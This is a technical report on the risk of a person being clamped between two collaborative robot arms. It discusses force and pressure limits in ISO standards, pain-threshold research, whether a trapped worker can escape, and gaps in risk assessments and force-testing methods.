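The model in *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) is a good candidate for the missing part. It divides the impact into two stages. In the first, the robot's controller treats the resistance as a speed error and compensates for it, so the arm keeps moving at the commanded speed while the force rises. The second begins when the force or torque reaches the safety threshold and the arm starts an emergency stop. The distance the contact point travels while the arm brakes then determines the peak force.

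With a hand stiffness of 75 N/mm, each millimeter of compression adds 75 N of force. The force reaches the quasi-static limit after 1.9 mm of compression and the transient limit after 3.7 mm. At 0.25 m/s, the arm covers 3.7 mm in 15 milliseconds.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two arms starts to brake at 100 N and needs another 1.5 mm to stop. If one arm presses the person against a table, the force reaches 100 N + 1.5 mm × 75 N/mm = 213 N. If both arms are advancing, both detect 100 N at about the same time and each moves another 1.5 mm, so braking adds twice as much force and the total reaches 325 N. A better brake or a lower threshold on the left arm can't make up for a right arm that takes longer to stop.

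ABB researchers Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022) tried to build this behavior into the specification's formula in *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*. Their model estimates the contact force and the permitted speed from the robot's collision sensitivity as well as from the masses. They checked it against collision measurements on an ABB CRB 15000. The model addresses clamping between the arm and "surrounding structures", which would include a braked second arm. If the second arm were moving, the model would also need that arm's speed and collision sensitivity.

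ABB's manual for the CRB 15000 describes a software function that calculates the maximum tool force and speed for contact with people. The function is a convenient starting point, but a speed calculated for one arm is valid only for the contact the integrator described to the software.

### When the hand has come to rest

In the holding phase, the two arms press on the hand equally hard. If each presses with 100 N, the squeeze is 100 N, not 200 N, just as the tension in a rope is 100 N when two people each pull on it with 100 N.

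The force limits already account for the opposing force. When a robot presses on a sensor with 100 N, the table under the sensor pushes back with 100 N, and the sensor shows 100 N. An integrator should compare the clamping force between two arms with the limit in the same way, without adding the two readings.

The forces on the two sides of the body part are nearly as well balanced during the impact phase if the body part is light. In the worked example, the hand's inertia makes the forces on its two sides differ by less than 10 N. For a torso the difference can be much larger, because accelerating 40 kg takes considerable force.

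Forces add up when both robots push the same way against a third surface. If both arms press a worker's hand onto a bench with 100 N each, the bench pushes back with 200 N. Each arm's force is 40 N below the quasi-static limit of 140 N, but the force on the palm is 60 N above it. If the arms instead push at right angles to each other and drive the hand into a corner, their combined force is 141 N, just over the limit. Forces also add up when two robots lower a shared load onto a hand, and each robot may register only its own half of the force.

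Pressure depends on the contact area as well as the force, so the two arms can exert different pressures. Suppose the left arm presses on the palm with 100 N through a flat pad of 4 cm², while the right arm rests against the back of the hand with a gripper edge of 0.4 cm². If the force is spread evenly over each surface, the pressure is 25 N/cm² on the palm and 250 N/cm² on the back of the hand. The pressure on the palm is about a tenth of the limit there, but the stationary right arm exceeds the quasi-static limit of 190 to 200 N/cm² for the back of the hand.

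At the full 140 N, the right arm would have to touch the back of the hand over at least 0.74 cm² to stay within the hand's pressure limit, and over a larger area if the pressure is concentrated along an edge.

Zanella and colleagues note that when pressure is the deciding limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. With two robots, an integrator can use the higher speed only if both contact surfaces are large enough. According to a hypothesis in a research report for DGUV (2019), a small surface may also lower the force that a person can tolerate, because pain signals from the skin converge in the spinal cord.

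### Transient or quasi-static?

Kirschner and colleagues show that the 2016 specification is inconsistent about a clamp that ends within half a second because the robot backs off. The opening definitions depend only on whether the body part can recoil, so they make this clamp a quasi-static contact. But a later passage describes quasi-static contacts as extended and transient contacts as short, and the clamp's duration fits the transient description.

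They found that integrators could reasonably arrive at very different results:

- Someone who regards the contact as transient and uses the free mass of the hand may run the worked example at 1.35 m/s. The model predicts more than 1,200 N if the hand is actually clamped at that speed.
- Treating the contact as transient but the hand as immovable gives 0.31 m/s.
- A reader who goes by the opening definitions calls the contact quasi-static and has to measure it, since the specification has no formula for this case. The limit is 140 N, which corresponds to about 0.15 m/s in the model.
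- It is also possible to call the contact quasi-static, measure it, and still apply 280 N because it is short.

The first of these is indefensible for a hand clamped between two robots, because it uses the mass of a hand that is free to move. The others differ in whether they apply a limit of 280 N or 140 N.

At 0.25 m/s, which limit applies matters only if the right arm is standing still. The calculated force is then 226 N if that arm is braked and 160 N if it can drift. Both values are below the transient limit, but they exceed the quasi-static limit by 86 N and 20 N respectively. If both arms are advancing, the force is 319 N, which exceeds both limits.

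DGUV's rule for testing clamps seems the most sensible compromise. It allows a brief peak of up to 280 N but limits the lasting force to 140 N, so the 226 N peak is acceptable if the force then falls below 140 N. Whether it does depends on the robot. In the tests by Svarny and colleagues, the UR10e bounced back from the sensor by itself, so they considered 280 N appropriate for it. The KUKA arm stayed in contact and oscillated, so they would limit it to 140 N.

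Changing an arm's safety equipment can also change which force limit restricts its speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes tests of a UR10e with a touch-sensitive skin. Connecting the skin to the emergency stop allowed the arm to move at 0.45 m/s, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 m/s otherwise. This was also the only configuration in which the force after the first half second restricted the speed, presumably because the arm stopped in place instead of bouncing back.

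Some researchers think the label "clamping" can be too strict. *SafePR* (2025) reports tests with a parallel robot, in which several legs move one platform, and a fixed pylon that stood in for a body part. It classifies its clamping tests as quasi-static but calls that choice debatable, because a real person could pull the body part away from the closing joint. It also estimates that the robot would end such a contact within 300 milliseconds. The point about pulling free is fair if there is an open way out. Between two arms, the person may still be able to pull a hand out sideways, but the second arm blocks the direction in which the first one pushes.

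Duration alone is also an incomplete measure of how much a brief clamp loads the tissue. *On Peak and Integral Criteria to Assess Physical Contact in Human-Robot-Collaboration (HRC)* (Clever, Byner and colleagues, 2022) proposes assessing contact by quantities that accumulate over its course, particularly energy, whereas the existing limits apply to peak values. Such criteria could eventually remove the need to decide which of the two labels fits a short clamp, but for now an integrator has to choose one.

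The argument for the 280 N limit assumes that the robot releases the person, which is less certain when there is a second robot. At a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the left arm has to retreat only 3 mm to remove the 226 N, which is easy if the right arm stays where it is. If the right arm is still advancing at 0.25 m/s, it covers those 3 mm in 12 milliseconds. A test of the left arm against a table would show a clean release whether or not the right arm would keep advancing.

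Kirschner and colleagues object that the strict reading slows robots down unnecessarily, and in the model it halves the speed. They also needed about 0.87 hours of measuring to find a permissible speed for one position and one body part, and estimated 5.2 hours for three positions and two body parts. They propose separating the terms for recoil from the terms for duration, and giving integrators maps of measured forces so that they can start from a realistic speed. A 2020 draft of the new standard moved the disputed definitions into footnotes, which they did not consider enough.

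For two robots, 140 N is the better default limit for the whole contact. The higher limit is reasonable for the peak only if a test with both arms in place shows that the force drops below 140 N within half a second. In the worked example, the default restricts the left arm to about 0.15 m/s if the right arm is braked, and each arm to about 0.10 m/s if both can move toward the hand. Real forces can be twice the calculated ones, so these speeds need to be confirmed by measurement.

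## Can a clamp within the limits still hurt or hold a person?

A clamp at the limit hurts most people, because ISO set the permitted pressures at a level that three in four volunteers found painful. The permitted forces also exceed the force at which pain begins, by more on the chest and back than on the hand. Whether a clamp also holds a person depends on how long it lasts and how hard they have to push to open it. The experiments behind the limits provide little information about either, because they ended as soon as the load hurt.

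### Where the limits come from

Most of the force limits are older than ISO's specification. BGIA (2009), the German insurers' institute now called IFA, derived them from a literature survey and described them as orientation values that later research might change. The 2011 revision has the same clamping limits as ISO's table for the chest, back, skull and face, but 135 N instead of 140 N for the hand.

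BGIA wanted to prevent injury more than pain. Its recommendations rule out bloody wounds, fractures and any injury above the mildest category of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries. DGUV still names two possible criteria, depending on the risk. One is the pain threshold, and the other is the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise.

The pressure limits come from tests at the University of Mainz on 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. Researchers pressed a small, angular plunger against the skin with slowly rising force, and each volunteer ended the test when the pressure became slightly painful. The resulting ISO limits are much higher than BGIA's earlier ones. They allow 190 to 300 N/cm² on the hand, up from 60 N/cm², and 160 to 210 N/cm² on the back, up from 70 N/cm².

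These pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, according to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. Three quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain at that pressure, so the limits spare only the least sensitive quarter, not 75% of people.

### What later volunteers felt

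Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 body points. To test clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a plunger into the body part at 1 mm per second. The volunteer used a switch to signal pain, which made the plunger spring back. To test impacts, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same points at gradually increasing speeds until the volunteer said stop.

The table compares the standard's force limits with the ones the team proposes for blunt contact. The proposed values again use the 75th percentile, for a workforce that is 70% male.

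| Body point | Clamp, standard | Clamp, proposed | Impact, standard | Impact, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm | 140 N | 150 N | 280 N | 330 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 150 N | 280 N | 250 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 80 N | 280 N | 110 N |
| Lower back | 210 N | 110 N | 420 N | 180 N |
| Shoulder joint | 210 N | 60 N | 420 N | 100 N |

The hand limits hold up well, but those for the trunk are two to four times the proposed values. The team's statistical model makes it possible to estimate how many people a given force would hurt:

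share in pain at force F = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln F − β₀ − β₁x) / α))

Here x is the proportion of men, and the other parameters come from the measurements at each body point. For a slow push on the breastbone, β₀ is 3.61, β₁ is 0.64 and α is 0.30. With 70% men, the formula predicts that 140 N would hurt about 95% of people at the breastbone and about 73% on the back of the hand. The difference between the sexes is large at the breastbone, where the median pain threshold is about 37 N for women and 70 N for men.

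Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. If so, the same formula predicts that 140 N on the breastbone would cause bruising or swelling in about a third of this workforce, including roughly two thirds of the women. They add that only one pilot study has examined the onset of injury in several people, so the factor of three is a rough guide.

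*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports a similar gap between the onset of pain and the limit of bearable pain. In 40 men, the average force at onset ranged from 24 to 107 N across 29 body parts, and the average force at the limit ranged from 90 to 430 N.

The Mainz pressures seem less reliable than the hand forces. Behrens and colleagues tested 11 people with a plunger of the same shape, and the Mainz pressures were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz team reported 335 N/cm², while Behrens and colleagues reported 49 N/cm². The Mainz team also reported a force threshold of only 36 N for the abdomen, which is hard to reconcile with 335 N/cm² on a plunger of about 2 cm². The pressure film did not cover the plunger's rounded corners, so both teams had to estimate the missing values.

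Eleven people is a small sample, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 points in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, and their results were much closer to the lower values. For a clamped hand, the limit is in doubt mainly at the palm. Behrens and colleagues propose 60 N/cm² there, about a quarter of the standard's 260 N/cm² and the same as BGIA's old figure for the hand. For the back of the hand, they propose 170 N/cm², only slightly below the current limit.

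DGUV has submitted newer findings from its projects with the Fraunhofer Institute IFF, where Behrens works, to the standards committees for the next revision. The 2025 edition kept the old values.

### Who the volunteers were

All these thresholds come from adults, mostly healthy ones, and none of the groups included children or frail older people. Behrens and colleagues accepted people between 16 and 67 and excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications or distort the results. Body weight may also affect the thresholds, but the evidence conflicts. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* cites research that found significantly lower pain thresholds in obese people, whereas Behrens and colleagues consider body mass index a minor influence at most.

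BGIA dealt with this by restricting who may work with the robot. Workers exposed to collisions must be healthy, and a plant physician determines whether they are fit for the task. The employer should also have their physical ability checked regularly. Without such checks, an integrator can't assume that a limit measured on healthy adults suits everyone within reach of the robots.

### Does a short clamp justify twice the force?

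BGIA was more cautious about short contacts than ISO is. Its impact limits were 1.0 to 1.5 times its clamping limits, averaging about 1.3. Its impact limit for the hand was 180 N, compared with 280 N today. Zanella and colleagues describe BGIA's work as covering only quasi-static contact, but its table has a separate column for impacts. DGUV calls the factors behind the newer limits estimates that can now be checked.

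Behrens and colleagues found that the force limit for an impact averaged 1.8 times the limit for a slow push, ranging from 1.1 to 2.7. For pressure under a small plunger, the average ratio was 2.8. The force ratio reaches two at only 5 of the 24 body points in their table, four of them on the palm, thumb or fingers. It is about 1.7 on the back of the hand and 1.3 on the breastbone. Doubling the slow-push limit for impacts is therefore reasonable for the palm, slightly generous for the back of the hand and too generous for the breastbone.

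In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum at the unfastened upper arms and thighs of 37 men. They saw reddened skin in two cases and no bruises. On average, the force peaked 28 to 41 milliseconds after contact, depending on the body part and the shape of the pendulum. The impacts were much shorter than the half second for which the higher limit applies. Pressing with 280 N for 0.4 seconds would still count as a short contact by duration, but it would load the tissue for about ten times as long as these impacts took to peak.

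In their impact tests, Behrens and colleagues strapped each body part in place to keep it aligned. They argued that the results still represent a free collision because the pendulum bounced back. The setup is also a fair model of a short clamp, in which a person's hand is already resting against one robot arm when the other strikes it and retreats. The proposed impact limits, 250 N for the back of the hand and 110 N for the breastbone, would then also apply to a short clamp.

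### The factor of 20

Some published differences between free and constrained contact are much larger. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Jakob Thumm and colleagues write that safe contact forces are up to 20 times higher when a person can move freely than when a robot clamps them. Later, they instead describe the difference as a factor of 5 to 20 in the impact speeds at which critical skin injuries occur.

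They cite two studies for the claim about forces. One is a 2021 paper by Kirschner, Mansfeld and others on impact forces in constrained collisions, so it can supply only one side of the comparison. The other, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reports tests of free collisions on pig feet.

The experiment used two pendulums. One carried a pig's foot or dewclaw in place of a human hand or finger, and had an effective mass of 2.6 or 6.4 kg to represent the hand and arm. The other represented the robot. It had an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg at the point of contact and struck at 0.25 to 2 m/s. Its tip was a wedge, a sharp corner or the edge of a sheet 1.5 mm thick.

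Of the 720 impacts, 333 cut the skin and another 19 damaged tendon or bone. Most of the rest left an imprint or no visible mark, and six were invalid. At speeds up to 0.5 m/s, the only cuts came from the sharp corner striking the heavier pendulum.

The team compared these results with its earlier tests on dewclaws that could not recoil, in which impacts at only 0.25 m/s easily cut the skin. The masses and speeds that caused injury in free collisions were "more than double" those in the constrained tests. Kirschner and colleagues declined to compare the forces because the two experiments used sensors with different ranges and sampling rates. They do not report a factor of 20 for either speed or force. The top speed in the free tests was about 2 m/s, so a factor of 20 would require injuries at 0.1 m/s in the constrained ones.

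The two-mass model also predicts a modest difference between free and clamped contact. For the masses in this experiment, its factor of √(1 + m_r/m_h) is between 1.2 and 2.1, reasonably close to the reported doubling.

A free foot can withstand a faster impact than a clamped foot mainly because it moves away and so receives less force. Its skin is no tougher, so the ratio of the two speeds does not apply to force limits. An integrator who multiplied a force limit by 20 would count the benefit of recoil twice, once in the lower force and again in the higher limit.

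Both experiments show that a clamp can cut as well as hurt. Thumm and colleagues conclude from them that ISO's limits are too high to prevent skin damage when an edged object presses on a body part that cannot move. But the experiments tested brief impacts with edges and points on dead tissue, so they reveal little about pain from blunt contact. In the constrained tests, at most 30 N remained on the claw after the impact, well below what a lasting clamp can exert.

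### When the clamp lasts

The limit tables set no maximum duration for a clamp. BGIA has one column for clamping force, and ISO has one set of quasi-static values. After the first half second, 140 N on a hand is as acceptable for an hour as for a second. BGIA recognizes that a body part may be stuck "for a longer period" and applies both its limits when a force peaks and then settles at a holding level, but it doesn't limit how long the force may stay at that level.

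In BGIA's worked example, a worker holds cables aside while a robot plugs parts into a console. If the force differs from the expected value by more than 8 N, the robot treats this as a collision and reverses at once. BGIA assumes that this frees the worker, so it applies only the impact limit, not the clamping limits. With two robots, this reasoning works only if the space that the first robot opens by reversing stays open.

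The volunteers were under load for much less time than a person in a lasting clamp would be. At 1 mm per second, even 10 mm of compression takes ten seconds, and the load ended as soon as they felt pain. A force that is just painful after a few seconds may be much harder to bear after several minutes.

Sustained pressure can also restrict the blood supply. A blood-pressure cuff stops the flow to a healthy adult's arm at about 120 mmHg, or 1.6 N/cm². If two robot arms press on a hand with 140 N over an area of 20 cm², the average pressure is 7 N/cm², more than four times the cuff's. The comparison is crude because a cuff surrounds the whole arm, but it suggests that the compressed tissue could lose much of its blood flow at a permitted force. The loss would be serious if the clamp lasted for hours, though it would matter little for a few seconds.

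Prolonged clamping of the chest could also interfere with breathing. At BGIA's chest stiffness of 25 N/mm, a force of 140 N pushes the breastbone in by 5.6 mm. A healthy adult can probably breathe against that for a while, but the pain tests don't prove it. Behrens and colleagues measured force, pressure and tissue deformation but not breathing, and their volunteers stopped a blunt push on the breastbone at 65 N on average, less than half that force.

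The risk depends on how the robots hold the chest as well as on the initial force. If one robot gives way whenever the force rises above 140 N, the chest can expand against a steady load. If both have their brakes on, the gap between them is fixed, so a breath that would normally move the breastbone 4 mm outward would raise the force by about 100 N, to 240 N, unless the person breathed less deeply. A robot that moves forward when the chest sinks but brakes when the chest pushes back would be worse, because it could tighten the clamp each time the person breathes out. These are deductions from a stiffness value meant for collisions, so the figures are rough.

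The limits also apply to each body region separately. Under BGIA's values, a robot could press with 140 N on the chest and 110 N on the belly at the same time. The trunk would then bear 250 N, although neither region would be over its limit.

### Can the person get free?

Suppose the left arm at the bench presses the worker's hand against the right arm with a steady 140 N and gives way to any stronger force. If she pushes the left arm back with 100 N using her free hand, the load on the trapped hand drops to 40 N. If she pushes with 140 N, the clamp opens. Any push reduces the load, provided it doesn't cause the arm to brake.

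If both arms are braked, the same 100 N has almost no effect. To open the clamp, she has to make a brake slip, which takes about 700 N on the arm whose manufacturer gives a figure.

A standing person can push sideways only as hard as the floor allows before their shoes slip. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, that limit is 343 N for a 70 kg person and 245 N for a 50 kg person. Either could in principle open the yielding clamp, but neither could reach half of 700 N. If a wet floor halves the friction, the lighter person's limit falls to 123 N, too little to open even the yielding clamp. A person's actual pushing strength may be lower than these limits, especially with one hand trapped or the arm at an awkward height.

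Someone wedged between two robots can brace against one and push the other, so their grip on the floor no longer limits how hard they can push. Only the robot that gives way more easily has to move. This helps if at least one robot yields, but the person may not be strong enough to move either arm if both are braked.

The worker might instead pull her hand out sideways. Friction against both arms would resist this. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 on each side, she would have to pull with 2 × 0.5 × 140 N = 140 N to escape a 140 N clamp. She may manage that if the surfaces are smooth, but a sleeve, a ring or a gripper edge could catch, and pulling drags the compressed skin across the clamping surfaces.

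The pain limits don't cover this dragging. Behrens and colleagues could not study the effect of shear in their clamping tests because their device measured force in only one direction. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) describes experiments with angled impacts on pig feet to find out whether testing perpendicular impacts is enough. The feet were free to move, however, so these experiments differ from a hand being dragged out of a clamp.

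The best argument that pain limits also prevent restraint is that they keep the robot's pressing force low enough for a healthy adult to overcome. Pain also prompts people to pull away before they are stuck. If the robot stays compliant and there is room to the side, a person will usually be able to free a clamped hand. DGUV's advice to confine unavoidable clamps to the arms and hands also helps, because the person can still breathe, shout and use the other hand.

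The argument that the limits don't protect people enough is stronger for two robots. The limits restrict how hard a robot may press on a person, but not how firmly it may hold its position when the person pushes back. The volunteers could end each test with a switch or a word, but a worker between two braked arms may not be able to do either. Two arms could also close around her wrist and stop without pressing on it. The force and pressure would be zero, but she couldn't pull her hand out if it was wider than the gap.

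## Do risk assessments look for a person between two robots?

Official texts mention the case, but assessments tend to omit it as they get closer to the actual machine. ISO's 2016 definition of quasi-static contact includes clamping against a moving part of the cell. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, lists trapping between a robot and "another robot" as a hazard. But the examples in guides mostly put a fixture, a pallet or a machine part behind the person, and the usual force test puts a rigid stand there. An integrator can therefore follow this advice carefully without examining the space between two robots.

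### What ISO requires

According to DGUV, the EU Machinery Directive requires a risk assessment, which the manufacturer or integrator must have documented before the machine goes on sale. A single robot counts as partly completed machinery. The complete machine consists of the robot or robots with their tools, workpieces and devices, so when two arms at a bench form one system, one assessment has to cover both.

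The introduction to ISO's 2016 specification calls for assessing the workplace as well as the robot system. A second robot is part of that workplace even if it belongs to a neighboring cell.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, counts supporting machinery as part of a robot application. This clearly includes an arm that holds a part while another arm drives screws into it, but it may not include an arm that serves a different production line and only reaches across the same bench.

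ISO also explains that robot applications are too varied for a complete list of significant hazards, so an integrator can't dismiss clamping between two robots just because it is missing from a list. The edition covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. DGUV counts picking up falling parts among the situations an integrator should foresee, which would include a worker grabbing for a screw that has dropped between two arms.

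Several clauses of the 2025 edition look relevant to two robots. ISO publishes their headings for free but charges for the full text, and the headings alone don't show what the clauses require. The last column of this table lists questions to check against the full text.

| Clause | Subject, according to the heading | What to check for two robots |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.2 | Assessing the risk of contact between the application's moving parts and operators | Does it cover what is behind the person? |
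| 5.3.2 | Span-of-control | Which robots does each control device act on? |
| 5.3.4 | Operational modes with multi-robot applications or robot cells | May one robot run automatically while someone programs the other? |
| 5.4.5 | Prevention of trapping within the safeguarded space | Does "trapping" include being squeezed, or only being shut in? |
| 5.7.9 | Simultaneous motion | Does it apply to production, or only to motion that an operator commands? |
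| 5.13 | Adjacent robot cells | Does it cover a person within reach of both cells? |

The heading of clause 4.3.2 uses the plural "moving parts", and both arms can count as such parts under the definition of a robot application. But the heading refers to contact between those parts and the operator, so it is unclear whether the integrator must also examine what keeps the operator from moving away.

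Clause 5.4.5 may be about a worker locked inside a fence, although it sounds like the closest match to a worker squeezed between two arms. An annex to the European version of the standard links the clause to the Machinery Directive's requirement on the "risk of being trapped in a machine". The clause's wording and the directive's both fit the locked-in worker at least as well as the squeezed one.

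The same annex, in ISO's European text, lists the clauses a manufacturer can follow to be presumed to meet the directive. They are all in chapters 5, 6 and 7, but the rules on risk assessment are in chapter 4. An integrator who has followed clause 4.3.2 therefore can't rely on the presumption to show that the assessment was good enough.

Judging by the page numbers, ISO devotes little space to the use of several robots. The clauses on span of control and on multi-robot modes begin on the same page, along with two others. The clause on adjacent cells takes up less than a page, while the annex on validating power and force limiting runs to 17. A short clause can still be strict, but it has little room for worked examples.

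ISO may have given adjacent robot cells more attention late in the revision. The final edition has a main heading for them, but the contents list of ISO's 2020 draft does not. That list shows only main headings, so the draft may have covered the subject under another heading.

### Robots that are weak by construction

The companion standard for the robot itself, ISO 10218-1, also has a 2025 edition, which divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain the conditions for the weaker class, Class I. All three work at Inail, Italy's insurance institute for accidents at work. A Class I robot has to meet every one of these limits:

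- The moving parts of each manipulator, or arm, weigh at most 10 kg.
- The tool can move at no more than 250 mm/s.
- Each manipulator can exert a force of at most 50 N.

The robot must meet the limits by its construction, without relying on safety functions. Every other robot is in Class II. The 10 kg limit excludes the base of a fixed arm, but the manufacturer has to count a base that moves. Ferraro and colleagues therefore expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II.

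Two of the limits apply to each manipulator, and ISO defines an industrial robot as one or more manipulators with their controls. By these definitions, a two-armed robot could have 20 kg of moving parts and press with 50 N from each arm, and still be in Class I. This is an inference, but it means that a robot's Class I label is not enough to determine what happens to a person between its arms.

The 50 N limit keeps a lasting squeeze on a hand below the quasi-static limit of 140 N, even with two arms. The force is 50 N on a hand at rest between them, or 100 N if both arms press it onto the bench. On a face, 100 N would exceed the limit of 65 N.

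The impact is harder to judge. Under the specification's half-mass rule, a 10 kg arm with no tool has an effective mass of 5 kg. In the two-mass model, such an arm moving at 0.25 m/s clamps a hand against a table with a peak force of about 153 N. Two such arms approaching each other, each at that speed, reach about 217 N. The 10 kg limit leaves out the tool, because ISO 10218-1 does not count the tool as part of the robot. With a 2 kg tool on each arm, the peak rises to about 256 N. All three forces are above 140 N but below the transient limit of 280 N.

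Whether a real Class I robot could produce such peaks depends on how the manufacturer has to measure the 50 N. The standard's test covers the greatest downward and sideways clamping force. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the standard does not clearly define "clamping force". They take it to mean the force in the worst quasi-static contact. If the test also captured the impact peak, an arm that reached 153 N would not qualify as Class I. They also found two different minimum contact areas in the draft, 0.5 cm² and 1 cm². At 50 N, these give pressures of 100 and 50 N/cm².

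They report that the 50 N comes from the Mainz pain study and is below the onset of pain everywhere on the body. That seems too optimistic, because the Mainz team itself reported a threshold of 36 N for the abdomen, and Behrens and colleagues found a median of about 37 N for women at the breastbone. A push of 50 N can hurt, though it is unlikely to injure a healthy adult.

None of the three limits covers how hard a person has to push to move a braked arm. A light arm probably has weaker brakes than a heavy one, but the classification doesn't guarantee it.

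The safety functions of a Class I robot may also be less reliable. Machine builders grade safety functions by performance level, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). Ferraro and colleagues report that Class I robots need only level b, which a single control channel without monitoring can reach, whereas Class II robots need level d. In one of their examples, a protective stop combines a robot's stop at level b with a subsequent gripper's stop at level c, and the combination reaches level b at best. By the same reasoning, a stop that depends on both arms can be no more reliable than the less reliable arm's stop.

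The integrator still has to carry out a risk assessment for a Class I robot. Ferraro and colleagues think the robot's limits could be enough to keep contact forces acceptable, which is reasonable for one arm in open space. For two arms, the integrator has to show that the limits keep contact forces acceptable for the pair.

### What guides put behind the person

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors, lists a limb being trapped between two robots as a general hazard. It also warns that the spaces in which robots can move may overlap, so that a worker busy with one robot can be hit by another or "trapped between them".

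The later part on collaborative robots defines quasi-static contact more narrowly, as occurring when a body part cannot move "at the time of contact due to being restricted by a fixed object", for example a fixture. This leaves out a second arm that is moving, and also the worker at the bench whose hand still has 5 cm of free space when the left arm touches it. Her contact would count as transient, so she could be exposed to twice the force, even though her hand is against the right arm a fifth of a second later.

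OSHA's categories make the two-robot case easier to overlook. OSHA calls robots "collaborative" only if they interact directly with workers, and it classes robots that interact with each other as non-collaborative. A bench where two arms pass parts to each other and to a worker fits both descriptions. But OSHA explains the two types of contact only in its advice on collaborative robots, and there the person is always clamped against something fixed.

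Other guides also tend to use stationary objects in their examples of clamping. A sample *risk assessment* from Axelent, a maker of machine guards, lists an operator crushed "between moving robot and pallet or machine parts" under the approach of a moving element to a fixed part.

| Text | What is behind the clamped person | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2016 definition | Another fixed or moving part of the cell | Covered by the wording |
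| OSHA, general hazards | Another robot or other equipment | Named |
| OSHA, collaborative robots | A fixed object, such as a fixture | Not named |
| DGUV, clamping examples | The tool area or a device | Not named |
| Axelent, sample entry | A pallet or machine parts | Not named |
| IBF Solutions, contact types | Not stated | Not named |

DGUV also lists typical situations that can lead to contact, including picking up falling parts, reaching into the work area by reflex, leaning in to watch, dealing with a malfunction, and being bumped by the arm, tool or workpiece. Any of these could put a person between two robots, but the list doesn't mention a second robot. DGUV does tell employers to assess the danger of being clamped with no way to get free, which would apply to a clamp between two arms.

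SafeWork NSW, the workplace safety regulator of New South Wales, Australia, publishes *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation*. They include a risk assessment for the whole life of a robot workplace, from planning to maintenance, and have a category for "additional equipment". An assessor could enter a second robot there, but the category is so broad that it does little to make the assessor think about where that robot will be when someone is hit.

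A short guide cannot reasonably illustrate every way a person can be clamped, and tables and fixtures are common hazards. But an assessor who walks around the cell and notes every fixed surface can still miss a robot arm that is out of the way during the visit and behind the worker seconds later.

Similarly, an assessor who treats a two-armed robot as a single machine may consider what each arm could press a person against, but not think of the other arm. OSHA does not include two-armed robots among the four typical robot structures it describes, which are jointed arms, arms that are rigid only vertically, gantries and parallel robots.

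OSHA advises a separate assessment for each of two identical installations in the same plant, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. The same reasoning applies to an installation next to another robot.

OSHA also suggests splitting some jobs into separate assessments to keep each from getting too long. This is sensible for unrelated tasks, but if one team assesses the left robot arm and another the right, each may describe its own arm correctly without examining the gap between the two.

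### What the force test can represent

To check a contact, a tester lets the robot hit a device that contains a force sensor and a spring. The spring imitates the stiffness of the body part, and a soft cover may imitate the tissue. DGUV requires the tester to fix this device in place, even when testing a bump in free space, because the results would otherwise be hard to reproduce.

A device fixed to a rigid support is a reasonable substitute for a hand backed by a braked second arm. If that arm is not braked, the test can overstate or understate the force. In the earlier two-mass example at 0.25 m/s, it overstates the force by about 41% if the second arm can drift away and understates it by about 29% if the second arm is advancing at the same speed.

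The usual setup also tests only one side of the hand. The robot touches the front of the device with its real tool, but the back of the device rests against a flat mount instead of the second robot's gripper. The test therefore doesn't measure the pressure that a narrow gripper edge would put on the back of the hand.

DGUV has the tester evaluate only the peak of a bump, but because the device is fixed, the recording may also show the force that remains afterwards. If it does, the tester could also evaluate the contact as a clamp and check whether the remaining force is below 140 N. This takes almost no extra work and would reveal some robots that pass when the contact is evaluated as a bump but fail when it is evaluated as a clamp against a stationary second arm.

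The Robotic Industries Association's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018), a US technical report, describes tests for both types of contact. It leaves out any force from the person's own movement. ISO worked this report and other documents into the 2020 draft of its standard.

Leaving out the person's movement matters more with two robots. Suppose the left arm startles the worker and she jerks her hand away at 1 m/s, into the braked right arm. With a hand of 0.6 kg, the two-mass model gives a peak force of about 212 N, four times the force of the left arm's touch at 0.25 m/s. The speed of her hand is only an illustration, and her arm behind the hand would add to the force. DGUV's test leaves out the lasting force on the assumption that she will dodge, and the US method leaves out the force of the dodge. Neither omission is safe if she dodges into another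 robot.

ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), an international specification for these force and pressure tests, does not cover how to identify contact hazards. The tester therefore measures the contacts listed in the risk assessment, and clamping between two robots goes unmeasured if the assessment leaves it out. The specification also excludes friction and shearing, which would matter when a person drags a hand out of a clamp.

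A gripper is a better model for testing two arms. Its jaws can close on a finger from both sides, so a sensor has to sit between them to measure how hard they squeeze. Two robots could be tested in the same way, with a lightweight sensor held loosely in the gap while both run their programs, and a spring and a pressure film facing each arm. The readings would be less repeatable than those from a fixed sensor, because a loose one is harder to align and its own mass affects the result. But they would include the effects of the second arm's motion, brakes and tool shape.

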